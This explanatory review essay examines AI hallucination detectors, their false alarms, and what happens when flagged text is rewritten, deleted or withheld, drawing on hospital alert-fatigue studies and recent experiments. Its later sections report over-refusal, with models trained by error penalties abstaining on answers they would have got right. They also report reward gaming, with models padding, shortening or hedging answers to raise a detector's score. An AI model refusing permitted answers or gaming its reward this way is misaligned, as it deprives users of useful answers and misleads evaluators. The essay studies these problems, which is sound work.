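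Other research is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review and a later study that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden. They also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff ignored the alarms or turned them off.

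True alarms are even rarer in computer security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts or skimming for the ones their software rates as severe, which leaves gaps a skilled attacker can use.

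People who don't rely on alerts may not feel fatigued by them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one participant said that staff felt no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that they didn't rely on them. Measuring only fatigue would make this system look successful.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, also sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers compared the first version's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model produced alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.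 Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

Doctors also learned little from the alerts. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. A detector of errors in AI text has the same problem if it mostly catches errors that any reader would notice, such as a wrong patient name at the top of a letter. It could have high recall and still add very little to what a reviewer finds alone.

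Epic disputed the study of its sepsis prediction tool. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributes the disagreement to different definitions of when sepsis begins and objects to Epic's reliance on billing codes. The study measured how many alerts the model would produce, not whether doctors became less responsive to them, though it is often cited as evidence of alert fatigue.

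Epic has since released a better version of its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. But at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, precision was still only 13% to 26%.

These figures count each hospital visit once, although the software scores patients repeatedly. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a precision of 14.5% when they counted patients and 4% when they counted every prediction. A writing tool that rechecks a document after each edit could produce a similar gap. It might flag the same correct sentence in ten drafts, and the developer might count that as one false alarm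 even though the writer had to dismiss it ten times.

### What laboratory experiments predict

Experiments are better than hospital records for testing whether false alarms cause weaker responses, because experimenters can control how reliable an alarm is. In "cry wolf" experiments in the 1990s, the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues had people work on a demanding task while alarms of varying reliability interrupted them. Most participants matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, responding to about half of the alarms if about half were true. A minority responded to all of the alarms or to none.

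Suppose someone reviews the clinical notes in this way, with a detector whose flags are right 12% of the time. If the reviewer checks 12% of the flags at random, they will check about 16 of the 132 true flags. The detector's recall is 90%, but the detector and reviewer together catch only 11% of the errors. A reviewer who can tell from the wording which flags look plausible will do better. Still, a developer who sets a threshold assuming that people check every flag may badly overestimate how many errors the reviewers will fix.

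A different problem arises even without alarms, because searchers who seldom find anything tend to give up sooner. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images and varied how many images contained one. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

This suggests that people reading the unflagged text will be more likely to miss errors. In the clinical example, 1.47% of all sentences contain a hallucination, but after the detector flags 1,117 sentences, only 15 errors remain among the other 8,883, which is 0.17%, or about one in 600. A better detector would make the remaining errors even rarer, and perhaps harder for a person to find. The size of this effect for AI text is unknown, because reading differs from glancing at images and an expert may notice a wrong drug dose however rare such errors are.

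### When reviewers trust the checker

Irons and colleagues provide some of the best direct evidence on reliance. They gave each participant 15 AI-extracted answers, about 30% of them deliberately wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw an explanation from a second AI model. The researchers had prompted that model to justify the answer it was given, so its explanations often supported wrong answers, although some pointed out the error.

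The three groups had similar overall accuracy, from 81% to 86%, but made very different kinds of mistakes. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the published averages imply roughly the following rates.

| What participants saw | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 40% | 2% |

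People who saw the AI explanation worked quickly and hardly ever rejected a correct answer, but they missed most of the errors. They also rated the original AI answers as more trustworthy than the other groups did. The experiment shows that people can check much less carefully once software has approved a statement. It does not isolate the effect of a missing flag, because a written defence of an answer is more persuasive than no comment.

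Highlights may also narrow a reader's attention. Mei and colleagues tested a second interface, called U-Lens, that listed doubtful phrases in order of priority. In interviews, 6 of the 18 participants worried that it made them read in fragments or overlook unmarked text. One admitted not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. These are self-reports, and the researchers did not measure how many errors people missed in the unmarked text.

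In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), professional translators received machine translations with suspected errors highlighted. Some noticed that the highlights had missed errors, so they began to ignore the highlights and check every sentence. Noticed misses therefore seem to give people a reason to read everything, whereas false alarms give them a reason to ignore flags. A detector may be more dangerous when its misses go unnoticed, because reviewers then have no reason to check the text it didn't flag.

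### Correct text that reviewers change

Sarti and colleagues also measured how highlights change editing. They had 24 professionals correct translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Six worked without highlights, and the others saw highlights from a trained detector, from the translation model's own uncertainty, or from edits that earlier translators had agreed on.

Among translators into Italian, those without highlights changed 5% of the text, while those with highlights changed 12% to 16%. The group without highlights might have missed errors, so the researchers also compared edits to the same passages. In passages that the trained detector marked, highlighting apparently doubled the editing, from 14% of characters among translators who saw no highlights to 28% among those who did. Translators into Dutch showed no such increase, changing 24% of the characters with highlights and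 28% without. With only three translators for each language and type of highlight, personal habits could explain part of the difference.

Extra edits can be harmless. Other professionals scored the translations before and after editing, and the scores generally rose in every condition. Translators with highlights also corrected 16% to 20% more of the 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as a missing "not". But a translated sentence usually has several acceptable wordings, so an unnecessary change may do no damage, whereas changing a correct drug dose makes it wrong.

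People can follow wrong advice even when they could have decided correctly on their own. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and paid online participants made tutoring decisions with or without AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw it chose wrongly more often than a control group without it. A false flag is also wrong advice, although the suggestions in this study were not flags on factual errors.

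Reviewers can also create false alarms. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), people compared short summaries with longer descriptions and marked the passages that seemed wrong. Experts re-examined a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly more than half. The researchers suspect that people marked a passage as wrong when they could not quickly find the supporting text. Participants in Irons and colleagues' experiment who saw only three passages may have done the same, since they rejected about 16% of correct answers. A human reviewer therefore won't necessarily remove a detector's false alarms, especially if the reviewer and the detector lack the same evidence.

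### Ranking flags and showing the evidence

Reviewers who can't check everything can use a ranking to decide where to start. With the U-Lens priority list, participants in Mei and colleagues' study spent an average of 0.13 of their five checks on correct text, compared with 1.75 when they saw a label on every sentence. Each check took 2.7 minutes instead of 3.5, and the whole task took 22 minutes instead of 29. Their judgements were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

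U-Lens also marked smaller pieces of text, explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check it, so its benefit may not come from ranking alone. An older hospital study does support the idea behind ranking. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes software that flagged unusual treatment decisions after heart surgery. Experts judged 25% to 66% of its alerts valid, with the highest rate for the most unusual decisions.

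Ranking works only if real errors tend to have the highest scores. It would work well with Detector A from the earlier example, but not with Detector B, which gives its top scores to both errors and correct sentences. A raw confidence number may not help people tell errors from correct sentences either. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reviews earlier research in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with a system's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate.

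Showing evidence beside the flag can help, but the effect depends on whether reviewers see the source itself or an argument about it. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, reviewers given source passages worked faster and detected errors at least as well as with the full article. The AI explanation saved more time but made errors harder to detect. Similarly, in *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning made people rely more on wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect.

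People rejected more correct answers when they were shown short passages than when they were shown the full article. This happened mainly with answers that drew on several parts of the article. A good compromise would be to show the passage first and link it to its place in the full source, so that a reviewer who finds no support in the passage can keep looking before deciding that the claim is wrong.

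### Fewer interruptions

Hospitals have tried to interrupt doctors only for serious risks. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which override rates fell after a hospital removed irrelevant alerts. But the alerts in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had already been screened for clinical importance, and clinicians still overrode 60% of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) finds that studies of systems with several levels of alert have so far established only that they are feasible, and only at single sites.

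A tool that checks AI text could interrupt the writer over a possible wrong dose and save a doubtful adjective in a list for later. But the tool must then rate severity as well, and its ratings can be wrong. Security analysts who skim alerts by severity score miss attacks that were scored too low. Severity is also different from confidence, so a detector can flag a harmless spelling variant with near certainty and a potentially fatal dose with low confidence.

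Another option is to limit repeated alerts. When Wong and colleagues simulated silencing the sepsis model for eight hours after each alert, the number of alerts fell substantially, but precision stayed low. Silencing saves people from repeatedly dismissing the same warning. It might also help them stay attentive, since Ancker and colleagues found a link between repeated reminders and lower acceptance. A writing tool could similarly stop repeating flags that the writer has dismissed, as long as it rechecks the sentence when the wording or the source changes.

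A cap on flags per document goes further, but the recent experiments on AI text don't test one. Mei and colleagues limited people to five checks, but the screen could show more than five flags. The 10,000 clinical sentences fill about 345 notes, so a cap of one flag per note would cut the 1,117 flags to about 345 at most. If the detector kept one of its flags in each note at random, only about 41 of the 132 true flags would remain. Good ranking would keep more, but clustered errors would limit the gain. If the 147 errors came in threes, they would occupy just 49 notes, and a cap of one could show at most 49 errors. Once a reviewer confirmed one of those errors, the software could lift the cap and show the note's other flags.

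## What happens when software rewrites, deletes or withholds flagged text

Many products automatically rewrite a flagged claim, delete it or withhold the whole answer, so no reviewer can dismiss a false alarm first.

Microsoft's documentation for its groundedness detection service, which compares AI-written text with a source, gives an example of rewriting. A draft names the latest product as SuperWidget v2.1, the source lists v2.2, and the service changes the draft to match. But if the source were out of date, the same step would replace a correct version number with an old one. Deleting the sentence would leave the user with no version number, and withholding the answer would also remove everything else in it.

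### A correction loop for cardiology answers

Masimov and colleagues followed individual claims through automatic rewriting in their audit of a cardiology question-answering system. They wrote 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. Of these, 100 described patients from published case reports and 60 asked for specific facts, such as the threshold for a treatment. A practising internist approved every question. The system then worked in a loop:

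1. GPT-5.4 answers the question from memory in six or seven sentences, under instructions not to hedge.
2. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer into claims and sets aside those about the individual patient, which a guideline can't confirm.
3. A search tool retrieves five guideline passages for each remaining claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable, with a one-sentence reason. Only "refuted" counts as a flag.
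5. GPT-5.4 receives the refuted claims with the reasons and rewrites the answer, fixing those problems and keeping everything else. The new answer returns to step 2, for up to three rewrites.

The researchers ran four search set-ups three times each on every question, producing 1,920 final answers. They then checked by hand all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had flagged before any rewriting.

| What the search tool covered | Flags | True hallucinations | Precision |
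|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages, such as whole tables | 141 | 63 | 44.7% |
| Small passages, such as single recommendations | 154 | 72 | 46.8% |
| Small passages from the right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% |
| Small passages from the right section of it | 154 | 78 | 50.6% |

Of the 606 flags, 284 marked true hallucinations, 235 were verifier errors on claims that agreed with the guidelines, 50 marked claims that only an outside source supported, and 37 were version mismatches. Flagging claims merely because they can't be verified is a common cause of false alarms in other detectors. This system doesn't do that, but its precision was still only about 47%.

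Many of the 606 flags are repeats, because each question went through the system 12 times. Grouping the repeats left 160 distinct claims, of which only 59 (37%) were true hallucinations. Of the claims flagged in all four set-ups, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one.

### How a wrong verdict spoils a correct claim

Suppose a guideline recommends a drug for patients with a risk score of 2 or more, and lists it as an option to consider at a score of 1. An answer correctly states that the guideline recommends the drug at a score of 2. The search tool retrieves the passage about a score of 1, and the checker refutes the claim because that passage lists the drug only as an option to consider. The rewriting model is then told to fix a mistake that doesn't exist. If it follows the checker's reason, it changes "recommends" to "suggests considering", which makes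 the answer wrong. It could also weaken the claim to say that the drug may suit some patients, which is true but much less useful.

Masimov and colleagues found both outcomes. They traced what became of each distinct claim by the end of the loop:

| Outcome | 59 true hallucinations | 75 correct claims flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
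| Made wrong by the rewrite | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged at the end | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The loop repaired 38 wrong claims but turned 15 correct ones into errors, or about two new errors for every five repairs. A developer who measured only the net change would see an improvement and miss the new errors. For this reason, the survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends counting corrections and regressions separately. It also warns that asking a model to try again without new evidence can introduce errors.

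Checking flagged claims with a second model before rewriting them would have prevented some of this harm. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge the 606 flagged claims again from the same passages. It refuted 234 of the 284 true hallucinations but only 113 of the 235 verifier errors. If the system had rewritten only the claims that both models refuted, precision would have risen to 61%, but 50 true hallucinations would have been left unchanged. GPT-5.4 also did not refute 20 of the 44 flagged claims that rewriting had harmed.

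### How many errors remain

The loop improved the answers overall. At the end, the checker flagged 76 claims in the 1,920 final answers, and 49 of those claims were genuine errors. They appeared in only 32 answers, or 1.7%. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 errors, or 35%. Another 26 were original hallucinations that the loop had failed to fix, three were version mismatches and three were other new errors.

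The other 27 of the 76 leftover flags were what Masimov and colleagues call phantom refutations, claims that were never wrong but that the checker still rejected after rewriting. An evaluator who counted every leftover flag as an error would report 76 errors instead of 49.

Masimov and colleagues describe a roughly tenfold reduction, from 284 hallucinated claims to 32 faulty answers. Counting claims both times gives a smaller reduction, from 284 to 49, or 83%. The 1.7% figure also excludes every error the checker accepted, including any that a rewrite introduced.

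To estimate how many errors the checker had accepted, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five that were wrong. Two answers, for example, put the threshold for an episode of fast heart rhythm at 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. The sample included extra claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. At that rate, about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims would be wrong, more than the 284 errors the checker caught. If those errors survived the rewrites and each was in a different answer, nearly a quarter of the final answers would contain one, or 5% at the low end of the range.

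The study's recall figures are too high for a similar reason. A single run found 36% to 41% of the 59 known hallucinations, and three runs together found 71% to 80%. But those 59 include only errors that at least one run flagged, so errors that every run missed don't count against recall. Running the system three times costs only a few cents more per question, but it also adds up the false alarms from all three runs, and each one could lead to a harmful rewrite.

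### Deleting the claim instead of rewriting it

Deleting flagged text, unlike rewriting it, adds no new text that could be wrong. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared deletion with two other repairs on answers from RAGTruth, in which human annotators had marked the unsupported passages. A first detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers, including 176 in which the annotators had marked nothing. A second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, then checked the 7,926 claims in those 916 answers and flagged 3,014.

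The researchers repaired the flagged claims with three systems. The first deleted them all. The second replaced each claim with the closest matching text from the source, or deleted it if the replacement failed a check. The third asked a model to rewrite the claim, with source text and then deletion as fallbacks. Another model, Llama-3.1-70B, checked the answers for unsupported content before and after the repairs, and found some in 91% of the original answers.

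| Repair | Claims kept | Text kept in the 176 sound answers | Answers the Llama judge still faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62% | 75% | 65% |
| Replace with source text | 72% | 87% | 69% |
| Rewrite | 79% | 90% | 71% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the Llama judge also faulted 78% of the sound answers before any repair. All three judges in the study still rated deletion the most effective at removing unsupported content, though it also kept the least text. The rewriting system rejected any rewrite that added a number, date or name missing from the source, and it ended up deleting 1,642 of the 3,014 flagged claims.

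Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to human annotations. Qwen flagged 2,584 of these, of which 1,035 overlapped a passage the annotators had marked as unsupported and 1,549 did not, a precision of 40%. Unless the annotators missed many errors, deletion therefore removed about three sound claims for every two unsupported ones. All three systems edited 83.5% of the sound answers.

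Deleting a flagged claim can remove correct content even when the flag is right. One claim said that a woman had been arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both, while rewriting the claim kept the prison term. Replacing a claim with source text can introduce text that makes no sense in context. In a description of a restaurant, this method replaced a claim about the atmosphere with a complaint about the menu.

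### Deletion with a statistical guarantee

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) describe a way to choose how much to delete. Their software splits an answer into claims and gives each one a confidence score, for example by counting how many of five other answers from the same model repeat it. People mark the claims in a set of sample answers as correct or incorrect. The software uses these marks to set a threshold for a chosen target share of error-free answers, then deletes every claim that scores below the threshold. If the target is 80%, at least 80% of future answers should be error-free on average, provided that the new questions and answers resemble the samples.

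Only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of errors, and raising that share to 80% meant deleting around half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, Mohri and Hashimoto deleted a quarter of the claims and raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. They used only 50 questions of each kind.

The original method removed far more claims in later tests. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied it to medical answers, and it kept only 6% of claims at an 80% target and 1% at a 95% target. Their own method, which combines scores from three models and sets separate thresholds for different kinds of question, kept 71% and 30%. On biographies, the original method kept 2% of claims at the 80% target, far below the half that Mohri and Hashimoto reported. It isn't clear what caused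 the gap, because the two teams used different sets of answers and Noh and colleagues were testing the original method as a baseline for their own.

They offer a reason why the method tends to delete too much. It judges each sample answer by its highest-scoring false claim, so a few high-scoring errors raise the threshold for every claim in every future answer. In one of their examples, an answer comparing two psychiatric drugs made 21 claims, two of which were false. An ideal filter would delete only those two.

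These retention figures count all surviving claims, correct or not. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, also reported how many claims were supported before and after deletion, which lets readers estimate how many correct ones were deleted. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna search Wikipedia and answer 60 questions from each of three benchmarks. At a 95% target, the results were roughly as follows.

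| Benchmark | All claims kept | Supported claims lost | Answers left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several sources | 24% | 74% | 64% |
| Natural Questions, real Google searches | 11% | 87% | 83% |
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | 43% | 52% | 49% |

Across the three benchmarks, the filter deleted between three and six supported claims for each unsupported one. On Natural Questions, for example, about 76 of every 100 claims had support before deletion. The filter kept about 11 of the 100, fewer than 10 of them supported, so it deleted 87% of the supported claims. GPT-6 Luna also judged which claims had support, so its mistakes affect these estimates.

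The guarantee doesn't measure this loss, because an empty answer has no errors and so counts as a success. The problem was worse in Rehman and Yeh's earlier *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, 96% of answers met the standard at the 95% target, but about 90% of answers were empty. Of the answers that weren't empty, only 72% had support for every remaining claim.

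Deletion can leave an answer that isn't empty but is still useless. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took answers that contained enough correct information to answer the question and measured how many still did after deletion. They found that strict targets often left too little information, and that the guarantee could fail when the sample claims came from a different model than the one in use, especially in mathematics. Adding false claims to the samples to match a less reliable model restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

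In mathematics, later steps may also stop making sense if a filter deletes a correct step they depend on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a step only along with the steps that support it. This made the remaining reasoning easier to follow, but at a 90% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with ordinary deletion.

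Software can also make a doubtful claim less specific, which *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) calls selective abstraction. An image classifier can output "dog" instead of "golden retriever" when its confidence in the breed is low, and a biography can give a decade instead of a year. A false alarm then removes only part of the information. For a drug dose, however, a less specific statement may be no more useful than none.

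### Withholding the whole answer

Withholding flagged text is the simplest response to build. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets developers choose whether a failed grounding check blocks the text and shows a preset message or only records the result. Blocking the text doesn't change the model, whereas penalties during training can teach a model to refuse on its own. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a system that can stop the model partway through an answer. A probe scores each token as the model writes, and if any score passes a threshold, the system halts and outputs "I don't know". On short factual questions, a stricter threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but fewer questions got an answer.

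The RAGTruth data allow a direct comparison of deleting and withholding. If a developer withheld all 916 flagged answers, users would lose every claim in them. If the developer deleted only the claims that Qwen flagged, most of the sound claims would survive, along with some unsupported ones. For the 6,921 claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to human annotations, the totals would be:

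| Response | Unsupported claims removed | Sound claims lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the flagged claims | 1,035 of 1,206 | 1,549 of 5,715 |
| Withhold the flagged answers | 1,206 of 1,206 | 5,715 of 5,715 |

Withholding removes 171 more unsupported claims but loses 4,166 more sound ones, or about 24 for each extra unsupported claim removed. That could be worthwhile if a single error might kill a patient, but it would not be for most restaurant descriptions and news summaries.

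If one flag is enough to block an answer, the gap between what withholding and deletion lose widens as answers get longer. For the 29-sentence clinical notes discussed earlier, at a false positive rate of 1%, deletion would lose 1% of correct sentences on average, while withholding would lose a quarter of the notes that contain no errors. Deletion and withholding lose the same amount when an answer makes only one claim.

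One advantage of withholding an answer is that the user knows something is missing and can look elsewhere. Deletion may leave no trace, and the remaining text can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose an answer recommends a drug and then correctly warns against giving it to patients with kidney failure. If the software deletes the warning because of a false alarm, the recommendation still matches medical guidelines, but a doctor who follows it could harm a patient with kidney failure. Software that deletes text could reduce this danger by marking the gap and letting the reader restore the sentence. It could also withhold the whole answer whenever the flagged claim qualifies another one.

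## How penalties for error teach models to refuse and hedge

A developer can also train the model itself to abstain, by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards the kinds that score well. What the model learns depends on how many points the developer gives for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know".

### When answering pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A wrong answer therefore scores no worse than "I don't know", so a model does best by always guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

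They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. Each question sets a confidence target, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.9. The expected scores for answers with three different chances of being right are:

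| Target | Penalty | 60% likely to be right | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure of an answer should give it when the confidence target is 0.5 or 0.75 and abstain when the target is 0.9. Abstaining still withholds correct answers, since 80 of every 100 such answers would have been right.

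Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for answering and abstaining correctly at whatever target the question states. A tester can check for it by asking the same questions with different targets and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that the targets may be somewhat arbitrary, because the harm of an error varies with the task and the user. But they argue that a stated target is fairer than a hidden one, since no model can suit every penalty at once.

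The rule works only as well as the model's estimate of its own chances. Suppose a model would correctly answer 85% of a set of questions about drug doses but estimates its chances at 70%. With a target of 0.75, it abstains on all of them, which is over-refusal. Answering 100 of these questions would have earned 85 points and lost 45, so the model gives up 85 correct answers and a net 40 points. With a target of 0.5, the same underconfidence would do no harm, because the model would answer anyway.

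Even estimates that are right on average can lead to over-refusal. For example, a model might be 95% accurate on half of its questions and 65% accurate on the other half, but unable to tell the two halves apart. It would correctly estimate its overall accuracy at 80%. With a target of 90%, it would abstain on every question, including the half it should have answered.

### When a detector sets the reward

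Developers can apply these penalties fairly accurately when a test has an answer key. Long answers rarely have one, so developers may use a detector instead. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, the detector scores them, and the model is adjusted to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A false alarm then lowers the reward for a true statement.

Take a hypothetical detector with 90% recall, and suppose that an unflagged claim earns 1 point, an omitted claim earns 0 and a flagged claim loses t/(1 − t). Making a claim now pays only if the chance that the detector passes it is greater than t. The model therefore has to be surer than

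(recall − (1 − t)) / (recall − false positive rate)

which gives the following minimum levels of confidence:

| False positive rate | Target 0.5 | Target 0.75 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 73% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 81% | Never pays |
| 20% | 57% | 93% | Never pays |

With a false positive rate of 10% and a target of 0.9, even a claim that is certainly true scores zero on average. At a higher rate, such a claim loses points on average, so the model does best by making no claims.

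Some real detectors would fail this test at much milder penalties. Under the strict instructions in Valjakka and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 flagged 66% of Llama's correct answers. If a developer had trained a model on those verdicts, adding 1 point for a pass and subtracting 1 for a flag, a correct answer would have lost about a third of a point on average. With the instructions based on truth, which cut the false positive rate to 12%, a correct answer would have gained about three quarters of a point. Extra detail seems to have caused many of the false alarms under the strict instructions, so a model trained on those verdicts could have raised its reward by leaving such detail out.

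A model can also learn other patterns in a detector's false alarms. If the detector flags "fever" whenever the record gives only a temperature, training will favour summaries that repeat the temperature and leave the inference to the reader. "In the 1880s" is harder to contradict than "in 1887", as is almost any claim once "may" is added. A detector that fails responses for declining to answer, as Lynx did in Ren's tests, would instead train the model not to abstain.

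### What factuality rewards have done in practice

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trained a model with several combinations of rewards. It measured precision (the share of the model's claims that had support) and how often the trained model's answer beat the original model's in a direct comparison.

| Reward | Comparisons won | Change in precision | Change in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
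| Factuality only | 43.5% | Rose | Not stated |
| Factuality and detail | 36.9% | Rose further | Rose |
| Factuality and relevance | 54.4% | +23.1 points | +23% |
| All three, with heavy weight on detail | 45.7% | +22 points | +88% |

Training on factuality alone made the claims more accurate but the answers worse overall, because some of the facts had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for detail made this worse, as the model padded its answers with true but irrelevant general statements. Adding a reward for relevance instead largely solved the problem. The experiment shows that a model can raise its factuality score without becoming more useful, though it didn't separate the effects of false alarms from those of correct flags.

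Rewards for accuracy can also shorten answers. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025), a model that handles images and text gave steadily shorter answers as its accuracy reward rose. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that had to judge whether a post broke the rules and explain its verdict. Its reward depended only on the verdict, and its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Neither experiment used a hallucination detector, but a model rewarded by a detector that checks only what an answer contains can likewise leave things out without penalty. Other rewards favour length, and according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models often learn from them to write longer answers, whether or not the answers improve.

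Most remedies add another reward to counteract the first one. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* penalises a wrong answer that is shorter than the shortest correct answer to the same question, which kept answer length stable. A grader's false alarm could undermine this, because a short correct answer that the grader wrongly fails would also incur the length penalty. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts prepared before training with rewards for general quality and a penalty for excessive length.

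Developers can also recheck the flags before they affect the score. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this in its version of a legal benchmark, where one material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero. One model lists suspected hallucinations, and a second rechecks each one and can dismiss it. The benchmark also grades each task on 44 to 90 criteria, so a model can't do well by leaving out most of the work. A training reward could combine the same two checks.

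### Measuring wrong answers against abstentions

The best-known current measure of this trade-off is AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a set of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a target of 0.5.

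Two models can reach the same net score in very different ways. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives results for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from which the shares of wrong and missing answers follow:

| | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 43 |

A different penalty would separate the scores of Astra and Argon. With no penalty for errors, Astra would score 63 and Argon 50. With a penalty of 3 points, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6. With a penalty of 9, both would score below zero, which is worse than a model that never answered. The models might answer differently if the question stated the penalty.

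These results don't show how much of Argon's caution is over-refusal, because nobody made it answer the questions it declined. But Argon got 5 percentage points fewer questions right than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older model that it easily beats on Artificial Analysis' overall index of ability. Argon may therefore have declined to answer some questions it would have got right, although it may also have learned fewer of these facts.

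A model that abstains more doesn't always get fewer questions right. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, and bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 86%. These figures imply that it got about 37% of the questions wrong and left about 6% without a full answer. Astra got more questions right than GPT-5.5, made about half as many errors and left three times as many questions without a full answer.

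The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that Google's model hallucinated on 4.2% of factual questions, but the true share must be lower.

Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and omits those that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with a net score of 67. It answers 79% of questions correctly, so it must answer about 12% incorrectly, which gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by the very small model LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A model that knows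 little can achieve a low rate by rarely answering, and one that never answers has a rate of zero.

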